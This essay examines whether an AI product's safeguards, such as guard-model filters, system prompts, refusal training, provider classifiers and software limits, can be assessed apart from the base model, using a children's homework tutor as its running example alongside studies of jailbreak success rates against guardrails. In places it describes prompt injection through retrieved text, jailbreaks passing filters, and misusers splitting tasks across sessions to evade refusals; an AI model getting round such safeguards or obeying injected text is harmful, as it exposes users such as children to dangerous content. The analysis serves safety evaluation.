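# Can the safeguards of an AI application be assessed separately from the model it is built on?

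## How an application is built on another company's model

Many AI products are the work of two companies. One trains a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The other builds an application on that model, such as a help desk for an online shop, a search tool for lawyers, or a study aid. Training a leading model takes more money and hardware than most software companies have, so they rent or download one and write the rest of the application themselves.

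The *base model* is the model as its maker supplies it. The *wrapper* is everything the application's maker adds around it: instructions, documents, tools, filters, limits, and the screen the user sees. The *upstream provider* is the organisation that makes or hosts the base model, and the *downstream developer* is the organisation that builds the application. A *safeguard* is any part of the model or the wrapper meant to prevent or limit harm. Both organisations have safeguards, and neither sees all of the other's.

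In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) study the whole deployed system, including its memory stores, monitoring and human operators, and note that this is broader than the base model. OpenAI similarly states in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, covers the model and not the entire product.

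### One question put to a homework tutor

Suppose a small company sells schools a homework tutor for children aged ten to fifteen. The model behind it belongs to a large company and runs on that company's machines. The tutor reaches the model through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. A twelve-year-old types that she has to explain, for chemistry, why nobody should mix bleach with other cleaning products. Her question is sensible but close to a dangerous one, so nearly every safeguard in the product is relevant to it.

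The tutor company decides who gets an account, so its control begins before the child types anything. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires developers whose products serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suited to the users' age. These may include filters, monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age checks where the use calls for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar list because it considers developers best placed to understand how their own users will behave. The company can also send each request with a code that stands for the child, such as a scrambled form of her email address. OpenAI uses these codes to block a single user who breaks its rules, when it might otherwise block the whole application. The provider sees the code, but only the tutor company can readily match it to a name.

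Her question then reaches the *input filter*, which blocks it or lets it through. This is often a *guard model*, a separate model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. The company could download an open guard model and run it on its own servers with the ready-made teen safety policies that OpenAI publishes for developers. These policies date from March 2026 and cover topics such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers them as a starting point, not a guarantee. The company could instead send the text to OpenAI's Moderation API, a free hosted classifier recommended in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. Running its own copy of a guard model lets the company freeze the version and study every mistake, whereas with the hosted filter it sees only the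 results, and OpenAI decides when the filter changes.

Next the application assembles the text that the model will process. This text begins with the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company has written and that the child does not normally see. The tutor's system prompt might tell the model to help only with schoolwork, to give hints before answers, and to explain hazards without giving directions for producing them. The company controls every word of the prompt, and the provider's machines receive it with each request. Some of the wording may come from the provider. For example, Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, which it tells organisations to combine with their own safety features because such measures are "not infallible".

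A system prompt works only to the extent that the base model follows it, and providers train their models to rank instructions by their source. In OpenAI's "chain of command", instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user have different levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when they conflict. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, but they can change defaults such as tone. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes three similar parties for Anthropic's models: Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its API, and the end users.

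The application adds *retrieved text* below the system prompt. It searches a store of textbook pages for passages that match the question and finds two paragraphs on household chemicals. Publishers wrote the passages, but the company chooses the store and can read everything in it. If the tutor searched the open web, a stranger might have written the passages. The system prompt, passages and question all reach the model as text, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a model may treat a sentence in a document as a command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a model can end up pursuing the wrong objective. A closed store reduces this risk, and Anthropic suggests restricting a model to a specific body of documents as one safeguard a developer can add.

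The company then sends the assembled text from its servers to the provider's, where the base model runs. The company has chosen the model's version and a few settings. It cannot inspect the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. It knows only what the provider publishes about the training.

Training also puts a tendency to refuse into those weights. In *refusal training*, the provider shows the model harmful requests together with responses that decline them, or scores its responses higher when they decline, until the model usually declines such requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the aim as a model that declines to help with harmful illegal activity but can still discuss sensitive topics with care. Such a model should answer the chemistry question but decline a request for instructions.

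The provider runs its own guard models around the base model. Anthropic uses versions of Claude instructed or further trained to detect particular violations during a conversation. When one of them flags a message, Anthropic can stop the response or add instructions to the system prompt. If it adds instructions, the model no longer processes exactly the text that the tutor company assembled. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, developers receive a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area. A refusal by the model itself carries the same mark, so Anthropic directs developers to a separate field to find out which classifier, if any, blocked the request.

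A developer can also have a second Claude model handle the requests that a classifier declines. Anthropic leaves this off by default for API customers. If the tutor company switches it on, each response names the model that produced it, and the name can change partway through a conversation. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model version, wrapper and settings, so the child may use two configurations in one evening's homework. OpenAI also notes that a model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has any information about the safeguards outside it.

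The model's output may include a *tool call*. A language model produces only text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format that the application's software reads and carries out. The tutor can use a calculator, look up the child's progress record, and message her teacher. The program that passes text between the model and the tools is the *scaffold*, which need not be a safeguard. The tutor company writes the scaffold and can log every call. The scaffold is also the natural place for fixed rules, such as allowing a session to open only this child's record and to message only the teacher named on her account.

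The draft answer passes through an *output filter* on the company's servers before it appears on the screen. The filter may be the same guard model as before with a different policy. The company can inspect the draft and the filter's decision, and the company chooses what happens when an answer is blocked, such as showing the child a stock apology or alerting a teacher.

The provider may keep a record of the exchange after the child's session ends. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers. But the tutor has users under thirteen, and OpenAI requires developers to set up zero data retention before processing such children's personal data through its services. This arrangement keeps customer content out of the logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. The customer becomes responsible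 for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's automated checks continue, but according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing ones evaluate each interaction separately. A newer system, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, looks for patterns across interactions and gives OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses from its strongest models for at least 30 days, even when a customer reaches the model through another company's cloud. Some eligible customers have a temporary exception. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes another arrangement, in which the records can be stored in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic runs the detection and sends the alerts to the customer. Who can read a child's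 conversation with the tutor therefore depends on the model and the contract as much as on the tutor's design.

Monitoring also affects the application. OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, block one child's code, or cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations. Both providers reserve the right to audit developers who serve minors.

### Hosted access, open weights and fine-tuning

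The tutor company has *hosted access*, which means the model runs on machines operated by the provider or a cloud company. The developer sends text to the model and receives text back, but never holds the weights. The provider can monitor this traffic as the contract allows, screen it with classifiers, and withdraw a model version.

The maker of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. If the tutor company used such a model, it could run the model on its own servers, keep one version for as long as it liked, and examine the numbers inside it. The maker would not see the children's questions, so the tutor company would have to do any monitoring itself. A developer can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, which then takes on the upstream provider's role.

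*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data. The tutor company might collect ten thousand exchanges in which good teachers gave hints and withheld answers, and train the model to respond the same way. Unlike a new system prompt, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is strictly a different model. Anyone who has a copy of open weights can do it. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service for models they host, running the training on examples the customer supplies.

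### What each safeguard needs from the base model

For assessing safeguards separately from the model, how each one depends on the model to work matters more than the order in which they act.

Some safeguards are instructions that the model must carry out, such as the system prompt or a reminder, placed after the textbook passages, that they are reference material and contain no orders. These instructions are only text, so they cannot be run without a base model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang class prompts with refusal training and other training methods as controls that improve behaviour but "remain statistical", meaning that they change how often something goes wrong without ruling it out.

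Guard models, by contrast, have their own weights and work whether or not the base model is running. The tutor's input filter needs only the child's message, but its output filter needs text from the base model to check. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness and AI safety, distinguishes filters that are themselves language models, toolkits for programming a set of checks, and filters that use other kinds of machine learning. Real products do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Of the tools that *guardscope* (2026) lists, Llama Guard is a dedicated screening model, while NeMo Guardrails gives developers a special language for arranging checks before and after the model call. LlamaFirewall combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules), a check of the system's actions against its stated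 goal, and a scan of any code the system writes.

A third kind of detector reads the base model's internal *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Engineers can train a small classifier on these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether a conversation concerns a dangerous substance, sometimes before the model starts to answer. The classifier is fitted to one model's activations, which are arranged differently in other models. Only someone with access to the activations can attach such a detector. For the tutor, which runs on a hosted model, that is the provider, and the tutor company may never learn that the detector exists.

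*Deterministic limits* are rules that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model produces. The tutor's rule about progress records is one example. If the model's output requests another child's record, the software finds that the number does not match the session and returns nothing. Spending caps, read-only access and a human's approval before an irreversible step work the same way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend such controls wherever the security property can be stated outside the model. In their example, a model may propose a database query, but separate software should decide whether it runs. Nobody has found a way to write "explain the hazard without giving directions" as a rule of this kind, so the tutor also has filters and a system prompt.

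### Four meanings of "assessed independently"

A claim that someone has assessed the tutor's safeguards independently of the model could mean any of four things.

It could mean that the safeguard was *tested apart*. A tester might collect five thousand messages like those children send, mark the ones the filter should stop, and run the filter on them with no base model connected. The school that buys the tutor wants to know whether the results describe how the filter works in the product.

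It could mean that the result is *valid after the model changes*. Suppose the company tests the complete tutor in September and moves it to a newer model in November. The system prompt, the filters and the rule about progress records stay exactly the same. Does the September result still hold, or does the company have to test the tutor again?

A third meaning is that the two safeguards, the filter and the model, fail on different requests. If the model refuses most of the bad messages that get past the filter, having both is much better than having one. But if the same oddly worded message gets past both, the second safeguard has added nothing for that child. Testing the filter alone, however carefully, cannot show which is the case, because it doesn't measure whether the model refuses the messages the filter misses.

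Last, the safeguards could be *separable in responsibility*, meaning that a failure could be assigned to one company. The tutor might give a child the dangerous directions because the input filter passed her question, the model answered even though the system prompt forbade it, and the output filter missed the answer. The providers' terms put a good deal of the responsibility on the developer. OpenAI makes developers solely responsible for ensuring that they and their users use its services lawfully. Anthropic makes developers responsible for safeguards against child exploitation on their own deployments, while it monitors API traffic for violations. These terms are between the provider and the developer, and the child's parents never signed them.

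## Does safety belong to the model or to the application?

If the homework tutor gives a child dangerous directions, her parents may ask whether the company should have picked a safer model or built a safer product around it. They would be assuming, as many people in AI do, that a model can be safe or unsafe before anyone builds a product with it. Companies, for example, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and lawmakers look for an amount of training computation above which a model counts as risky.

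The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the assumption is mostly wrong.

### The argument from missing context

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model usually has no access to that information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
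3. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by looking at the model alone, and nobody can leave the decision to the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due today and that she needs to open a link. Colleagues often send each other similar emails. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. They conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

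Suppose a thousand people ask a model for the same email in the same words, and ten of them are criminals. If the model refuses everyone, it stops ten criminals and turns away 990 honest people, or 99 for every criminal. If it refuses half of them at random, it stops about five criminals and turns away about 495 honest people, which is the same ratio. Better training can't improve this ratio, because nothing in the request separates the two groups. An email provider has an easier job, since its scanner can check a link in the email against a list of known malicious sites.

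Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model also can't detect whether a question is from someone's homework. A tutoring application can help with this, because its developer can state in the system prompt that every user is a pupil.

Their biology example is less convincing now. They wrote that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking biological weapons. A model's abilities therefore matter more than the essay suggests. But a more capable model has no more information about who is asking, so the premise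 about missing context still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in several ways. Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and attacks on the model itself, but they don't work those cases out. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on a chatbot's legal or medical advice. They also accept that some material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they want models to refuse to make it.

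Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and they consider this tradeoff worthwhile. So they accept that a developer can sometimes make a model safer without knowing the context by blocking some harmless uses too, although they don't think this is worthwhile for emails.

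One case suggests that the argument extends fairly well to accidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Nobody was misusing the model, but during limited use inside the company it failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. It then worked on both the model's own behaviour and the safeguards around it, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more control.

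### O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks that finding the best place for a measure takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where a developer should put a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what an assessor must examine to tell whether a use of AI is safe. Both sides could accept that a safeguard in the model can make its uses safer, even though examining the model alone cannot show whether a particular use is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to behave well is not useless, and O'Keefe agrees that some measures belong outside the model.

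They still disagree about how common the exceptions are. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against misuse must sit primarily outside the model, whereas O'Keefe wants to decide case by case. Much depends on how often a model can tell what a request is for. It can tell almost nothing from a phishing email alone. But if a user asks an AI agent to write the email, build a copy of a bank's login page and collect the passwords, the model can see the malicious part, and training it to refuse could help. A careful criminal would split the work between several sessions or models so that each request looked ordinary. Refusal training therefore probably works better against careless misusers than against careful ones, and neither side's general claim establishes how many of each there are.

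### Why "not the model" doesn't mean "the application"

Safety can depend on the model and the application together, just as whether a key opens a door depends on both the key and the lock. So showing that safety is not a property of the model alone doesn't show that a school can assess the tutor company's safeguards and ignore the model.

Whether a product is acceptably safe may depend on its base model, its wrapper and the way people use it. Safety is not a property of the model alone if even one model is safe with one wrapper or use and unsafe with another. Safety is a property of the wrapper alone only if, for any given wrapper, changing the model or the use never changes whether the product is safe. The phishing example varies the use but not the model, so it provides no evidence about what happens when the model changes.

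The tutor's system prompt is a simple counterexample. Given the same prompt from the tutor company, one model may reliably follow the instruction about hazards, while another may stop following it after a long conversation and give the directions.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake. Many of the defences they recommend are outside both the model and the application. These include email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses, and tools that detect automated accounts on social media. They also see promise in having whoever hosts a model monitor its use. An analyst who can look at hundreds of requests from one account can judge a person's intentions better than from a single request. A school that assessed only the tutor company's filters would learn nothing about these defences.

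The same wrapper can be safe with one model and unsafe with another, because the system prompt's effect depends on the model, and so does the child's protection whenever a filter misses a harmful request. But buying the safest model isn't enough. Even a very well-trained model could reveal a child's private record if the tutor company's software attached the record to another pupil's question without saying whose it was.

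Wrappers lack context too. The tutor's output filter receives the text of an answer, but no information about whether the child is sitting at a desk or standing at the sink holding two bottles.

Safety generally belongs to the combination of model, wrapper and use, but some narrower safety claims depend on only one or two of these. A spending cap, for example, holds whichever model the application uses. If a model cannot do a task, an application built on it cannot either, unless the wrapper supplies the skill.

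### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names with different safeguards, which makes it possible to see the effect of changing only the safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, so Mythos still has some safeguards.

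The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Anthropic put classifiers around Fable 5 to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifiers catch. Anthropic also ran hacking tests with Fable set to block such requests instead of passing them on. Fable made no progress on the tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, had the strongest hacking abilities of any model at the time. Anyone who examined only the weights would have to reach the same conclusion about hacking for both models, and would be wrong about one of them.

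Anthropic's reason for having two versions is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An answer that is useful to a security professional can be dangerous if an attacker gets it, and the model can't check which of them is asking. Anthropic therefore vets the organisations that apply for Mythos. This vetting, which people do outside the model, supplies some of the missing context.

Other results carry over from one version to the other. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share a model. This inference is reasonable for the answers that the shared model writes, but Opus 4.8 writes some of Fable's answers, so it also depends on how Opus behaves. That made little difference here, since Anthropic had found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour in the shared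 model and Opus 4.8.

The new model, however, handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, and parts of its child safety also had room for improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and planned to address them in training for later models. The tutor company writes its own system prompt, so it could not count on that change. A parent who found the model careful on claude.ai would have tested it with Anthropic's system prompt, so the result would only partly show how the model behaves in the tutor.

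Fable 5's safeguards also changed after its release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned in July with a new classifier, after US export controls had interrupted access. The classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted those controls in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were catching too many harmless requests. If a school had approved "Fable 5" in June, the same name would have covered a different set of safeguards by the autumn.

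Users can mistake changes in safeguards for changes in the model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned in July. An outside tester then showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

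In Anthropic's tests of attacks on the September models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. These failures illustrate why the combination of models and classifier matters. A test of Fable's weights would not have found them, because the fallback model produced the harmful output. A test of the classifier would probably have counted the same requests as successes for the classifier, because it had caught them and passed them to the fallback model.

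None of this shows that Anthropic's safeguards would work equally well around another company's model. Testing that would require putting the same safeguards around a different model, whereas Anthropic changed the safeguards around the same model. The example is also weak evidence about what wrappers like the tutor's can achieve, because the safeguards belong to the upstream provider and a downstream developer might not be able to build anything as good.

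### A measure inside the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that downloads them can run the model without any of Moonshot's filters, and Moonshot can't recall the copies, so it put a safety measure into the training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills.

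Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of what that training would otherwise have added to the hacking score. Most of the improvement apparently came from learning other skills, such as programming.

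This supports O'Keefe's view that some measures make sense in the model. Every application built on K3.1 Pro, even one with no wrapper, starts from the weaker version. The measure also works differently from a refusal. British and American government evaluators found that K3 helped with hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Had K3 refused, a user might have got around the refusal by rewording the request, but that doesn't give a model a skill it hasn't learned. However, someone who holds the weights can train the model further.

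Narayanan and Kapoor's premise also still holds. The cuts affect attackers and defenders alike, so a hospital checking its own old software gets the same weaker tool as a criminal. Moonshot points out that open models can help organisations secure neglected systems. The phishing example involved the same trade-off, but these cuts lose much less usefulness than refusing to write emails would. K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%.

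The lower hacking score also doesn't make an application built on K3.1 Pro safe. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The 81% was measured on these weights with one scaffold carrying out the model's commands, so a better scaffold might raise it.

Whether 81% is low enough depends partly on other companies' models. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own count, the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro but less than the version without the cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. By this standard, weights that are too dangerous to publish one month could be acceptable the next if another company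 releases a stronger model in between.

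## What testing a filter by itself measures

A *component test* runs one safeguard alone on a fixed set of inputs. For the homework tutor, this could mean running its input filter on a list of labelled messages with no base model connected. An *end-to-end test* would send the same messages to the complete tutor and look at what appears on the child's screen.

A component test of a filter gives two numbers. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Suppose a test uses 1,000 harmful messages and 4,000 harmless ones. If the filter lets through 50 harmful messages and blocks 80 harmless ones, its miss rate is 5% and its false alarm rate is 2%.

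It is easy to lower a filter's miss rate or its false alarm rate by letting the other rise. Many filters score each text and block it if the score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero. To compare filters fairly, a tester has to hold one of the two rates fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks got through.

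A small false alarm rate can also produce many false alarms. If ten of every 10,000 messages that children send are harmful, the filter above catches nine or ten of them and blocks about 200 harmless ones. The school would see roughly twenty harmless messages blocked for every harmful one.

Both rates are calculated for text that already exists. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) treat the filter as separate from the model so that they can evaluate it independently of what the model generates. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells such filters. Their formula for the miss rate gives the probability that the filter accepts a text, given that the text is harmful. But they also describe the miss rate in words as the probability that harmful content "is generated and subsequently accepted". Unlike the first probability, this one depends on how often the model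 produces harmful text, and it is the one a school would care about.

### Passing the filter and ending in harm

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks. "Guardrail" is their term for a filter or similar check around a model. They ran nine sets of jailbreak attempts against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with nine guardrails around it. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5.

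The *pass guardrail rate* is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through. The *attack success rate* is the share that ends in a harmful answer from the guarded system. For an input filter, only the attack success rate involves the base model. These are the averages over the nine sets for some of the input filters:

| Input filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that ended in a harmful answer |
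|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Prompt Guard let through many more attacks than SelfDefend, but almost the same share of all attacks ended in harm with either filter, partly because the model refused many of the extra attacks that Prompt Guard let through.

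The gap is widest for a set of 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Llama Guard let 95.2% of them through, yet only 4.4% ended in a harmful answer. The rate was also 4.4% with no filter, so the low rate was due entirely to the model. The first figure alone would make the system seem very unsafe, while the second alone might make Llama Guard seem excellent. With a different model, the filter would receive the same requests and still let 95.2% through, but the share ending in a harmful answer could rise a great deal if that model were more willing to answer in Bengali.

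Wang and colleagues count an attack as passing an output filter only if the model gives a harmful answer and the filter fails to flag it. An attack that the model refuses doesn't count as passing. Their two measures are therefore the same for output filters, and the pass rate measures the filter and the model together, not the filter's miss rate.

A filter's miss rate is roughly the attack success rate with the filter divided by the rate without it, assuming that the model gives similar answers in both runs. On 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts, 7.8% succeeded against the bare model and 2.0% succeeded with WildGuard checking the answers, so WildGuard missed about a quarter of the harmful answers. On 600 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the figures were 22.7% and 14.8%, so it missed about two thirds. The filter and the model were the same, but the miss rate more than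 doubled because the attacks were different.

### The formula for released harm

For an output filter, the harm that reaches users is a product of two factors:

**released harm = rate of harmful drafts × the filter's miss rate on that model's drafts**

The first factor obviously depends on the model. The second factor does too, because filters catch some kinds of harmful text more easily than others, and models differ in which kinds they produce. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of a model's harmful drafts that belong to each kind, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the filter's miss rates on each kind, then

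**miss rate on that model's drafts = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …**

The *m*'s are properties of the filter and the *p*'s are properties of the model. A benchmark has its own *p*'s, which its makers chose when they collected the examples.

Suppose a filter catches 98% of blatant harm and 50% of subtle harm. Its seller tests it on a benchmark in which 94% of the harmful texts are blatant, and it catches 95% of all the harmful texts. The tutor company is choosing between model A and model B. Model A produces four times as many harmful drafts as model B, but almost all of model A's are blatant.

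| Per 10,000 requests (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 200 | 50 |
| Blatant drafts | 190 | 20 |
| Subtle drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Blatant drafts the filter misses (2%) | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Subtle drafts the filter misses (50%) | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Harmful answers released | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Filter's miss rate on this model's drafts | 4.4% | 30.8% |

Model B produces far fewer harmful drafts than model A, but more of them get past this filter. If the company had multiplied each model's harmful drafts by the benchmark's miss rate of about 4.9%, it would have expected 9.8 harmful answers from A and 2.4 from B. The estimate for A is close, but the estimate for B is less than a sixth of the true figure, so the company would have bought the wrong model.

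The figures are made up, but the pattern is plausible. Refusal training might remove blatant drafts first, since they are the easiest to recognise, leaving the ones that are also harder for filters to catch. The ranking also depends on the filter. B would again be the better choice if the filter caught more than 83% of subtle drafts and still caught 98% of blatant ones.

A seller could make the component test more useful by reporting a miss rate for each kind of harm. The tutor company could then check a sample of its own model's drafts to see how common each kind is, and calculate the filter's average miss rate. Even without a sample, the company would know that the filter would release at most 25 of model B's 50 harmful drafts, because it misses at most half of any kind of harm in the test. This upper limit is loose, but it holds for any model whose harmful drafts are all of the kinds tested,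 as long as the filter catches different models' subtle drafts equally well.

### How much both factors vary in practice

The rate of harmful drafts can differ about elevenfold between models in the same application. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, such as a friend or romantic partner, in 1,300 invented settings. A simulated user pressed each companion towards a specific harmful behaviour, such as manipulating or controlling the user. Averaged over four conversation lengths, the share of conversations that became unsafe ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B.

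The average for all ten models rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn conversations. Ordinary users don't press this hard, so the rates in a real product would probably be lower. But the rise suggests that a tester who sends the tutor only single questions could underestimate how many harmful drafts its filter will receive during a long homework session.

The miss rate also seems to vary with the model, although the evidence is harder to interpret. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares guard models on ten older chat models' answers to jailbreak attempts. It reports the *F1 score*, which combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling.

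Some of that difference may be unrelated to misses. F1 also falls when fewer of the texts are harmful, and Llama 2 may have produced fewer harmful texts because it refused more often. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate has an F1 score of 90 if half the texts are harmful, but only 64 if a tenth are.

But this can't explain the whole pattern. If each guard's miss rate and false alarm rate were the same for every model, all the guards would rank the ten models in the same order, apart from chance. Instead, the original Llama Guard got its best score on Koala's answers, while WildGuard got its second worst. So the guards probably do handle some models' answers better than others'. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the filter's effect depends on the model.

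Training data is one likely reason that filters' scores vary. The original Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, whereas WildGuard was trained on answers from a wider range of models, and its scores varied less. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for finance, medicine and law, reports a direct test. When a stronger model wrote the harmful answers used for training, the guard improved on its specialist test and got slightly worse on public benchmarks. A filter's performance can therefore depend on the model that wrote its training data, even when that model isn't part of the product.

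The text around a query or answer can also change a filter's verdict. The tutor adds textbook passages to each question, and its filters might receive those passages too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five guard models changed their verdicts when five Wikipedia passages were attached to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The harmless passages reversed 10.9% of verdicts on queries and 8.4% of verdicts on answers. Of the reversals on queries, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage caused most of the effect.

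She and colleagues also sorted the verdicts by which of eight models had written the answer. Answers from Gemma-7B-it caused the fewest reversals for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 and the most for GPT-oss-20B acting as a guard. This is another interaction, and they don't know what causes it. For the tutor company, a component test on bare messages could be misleading if the filter will receive messages with passages attached. The company can fix this without a base model by attaching the passages in the test, but it can't fix the dependence on the answering model in the same way.

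### The same filters on new prompts

A component test can also mismeasure the filter itself, giving a miss rate that doesn't hold for other harmful messages of the kinds the filter is supposed to catch. The people who train guard models have access to most public benchmarks, so a guard may have learned to classify a benchmark's messages better than similar messages it hasn't seen.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The guards only had to classify the prompts, so the test involved no base model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

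Accuracy on the two parts is hard to compare because it counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The public part had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new part had 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A guard that rarely blocks anything will score higher on the public part for that reason alone.

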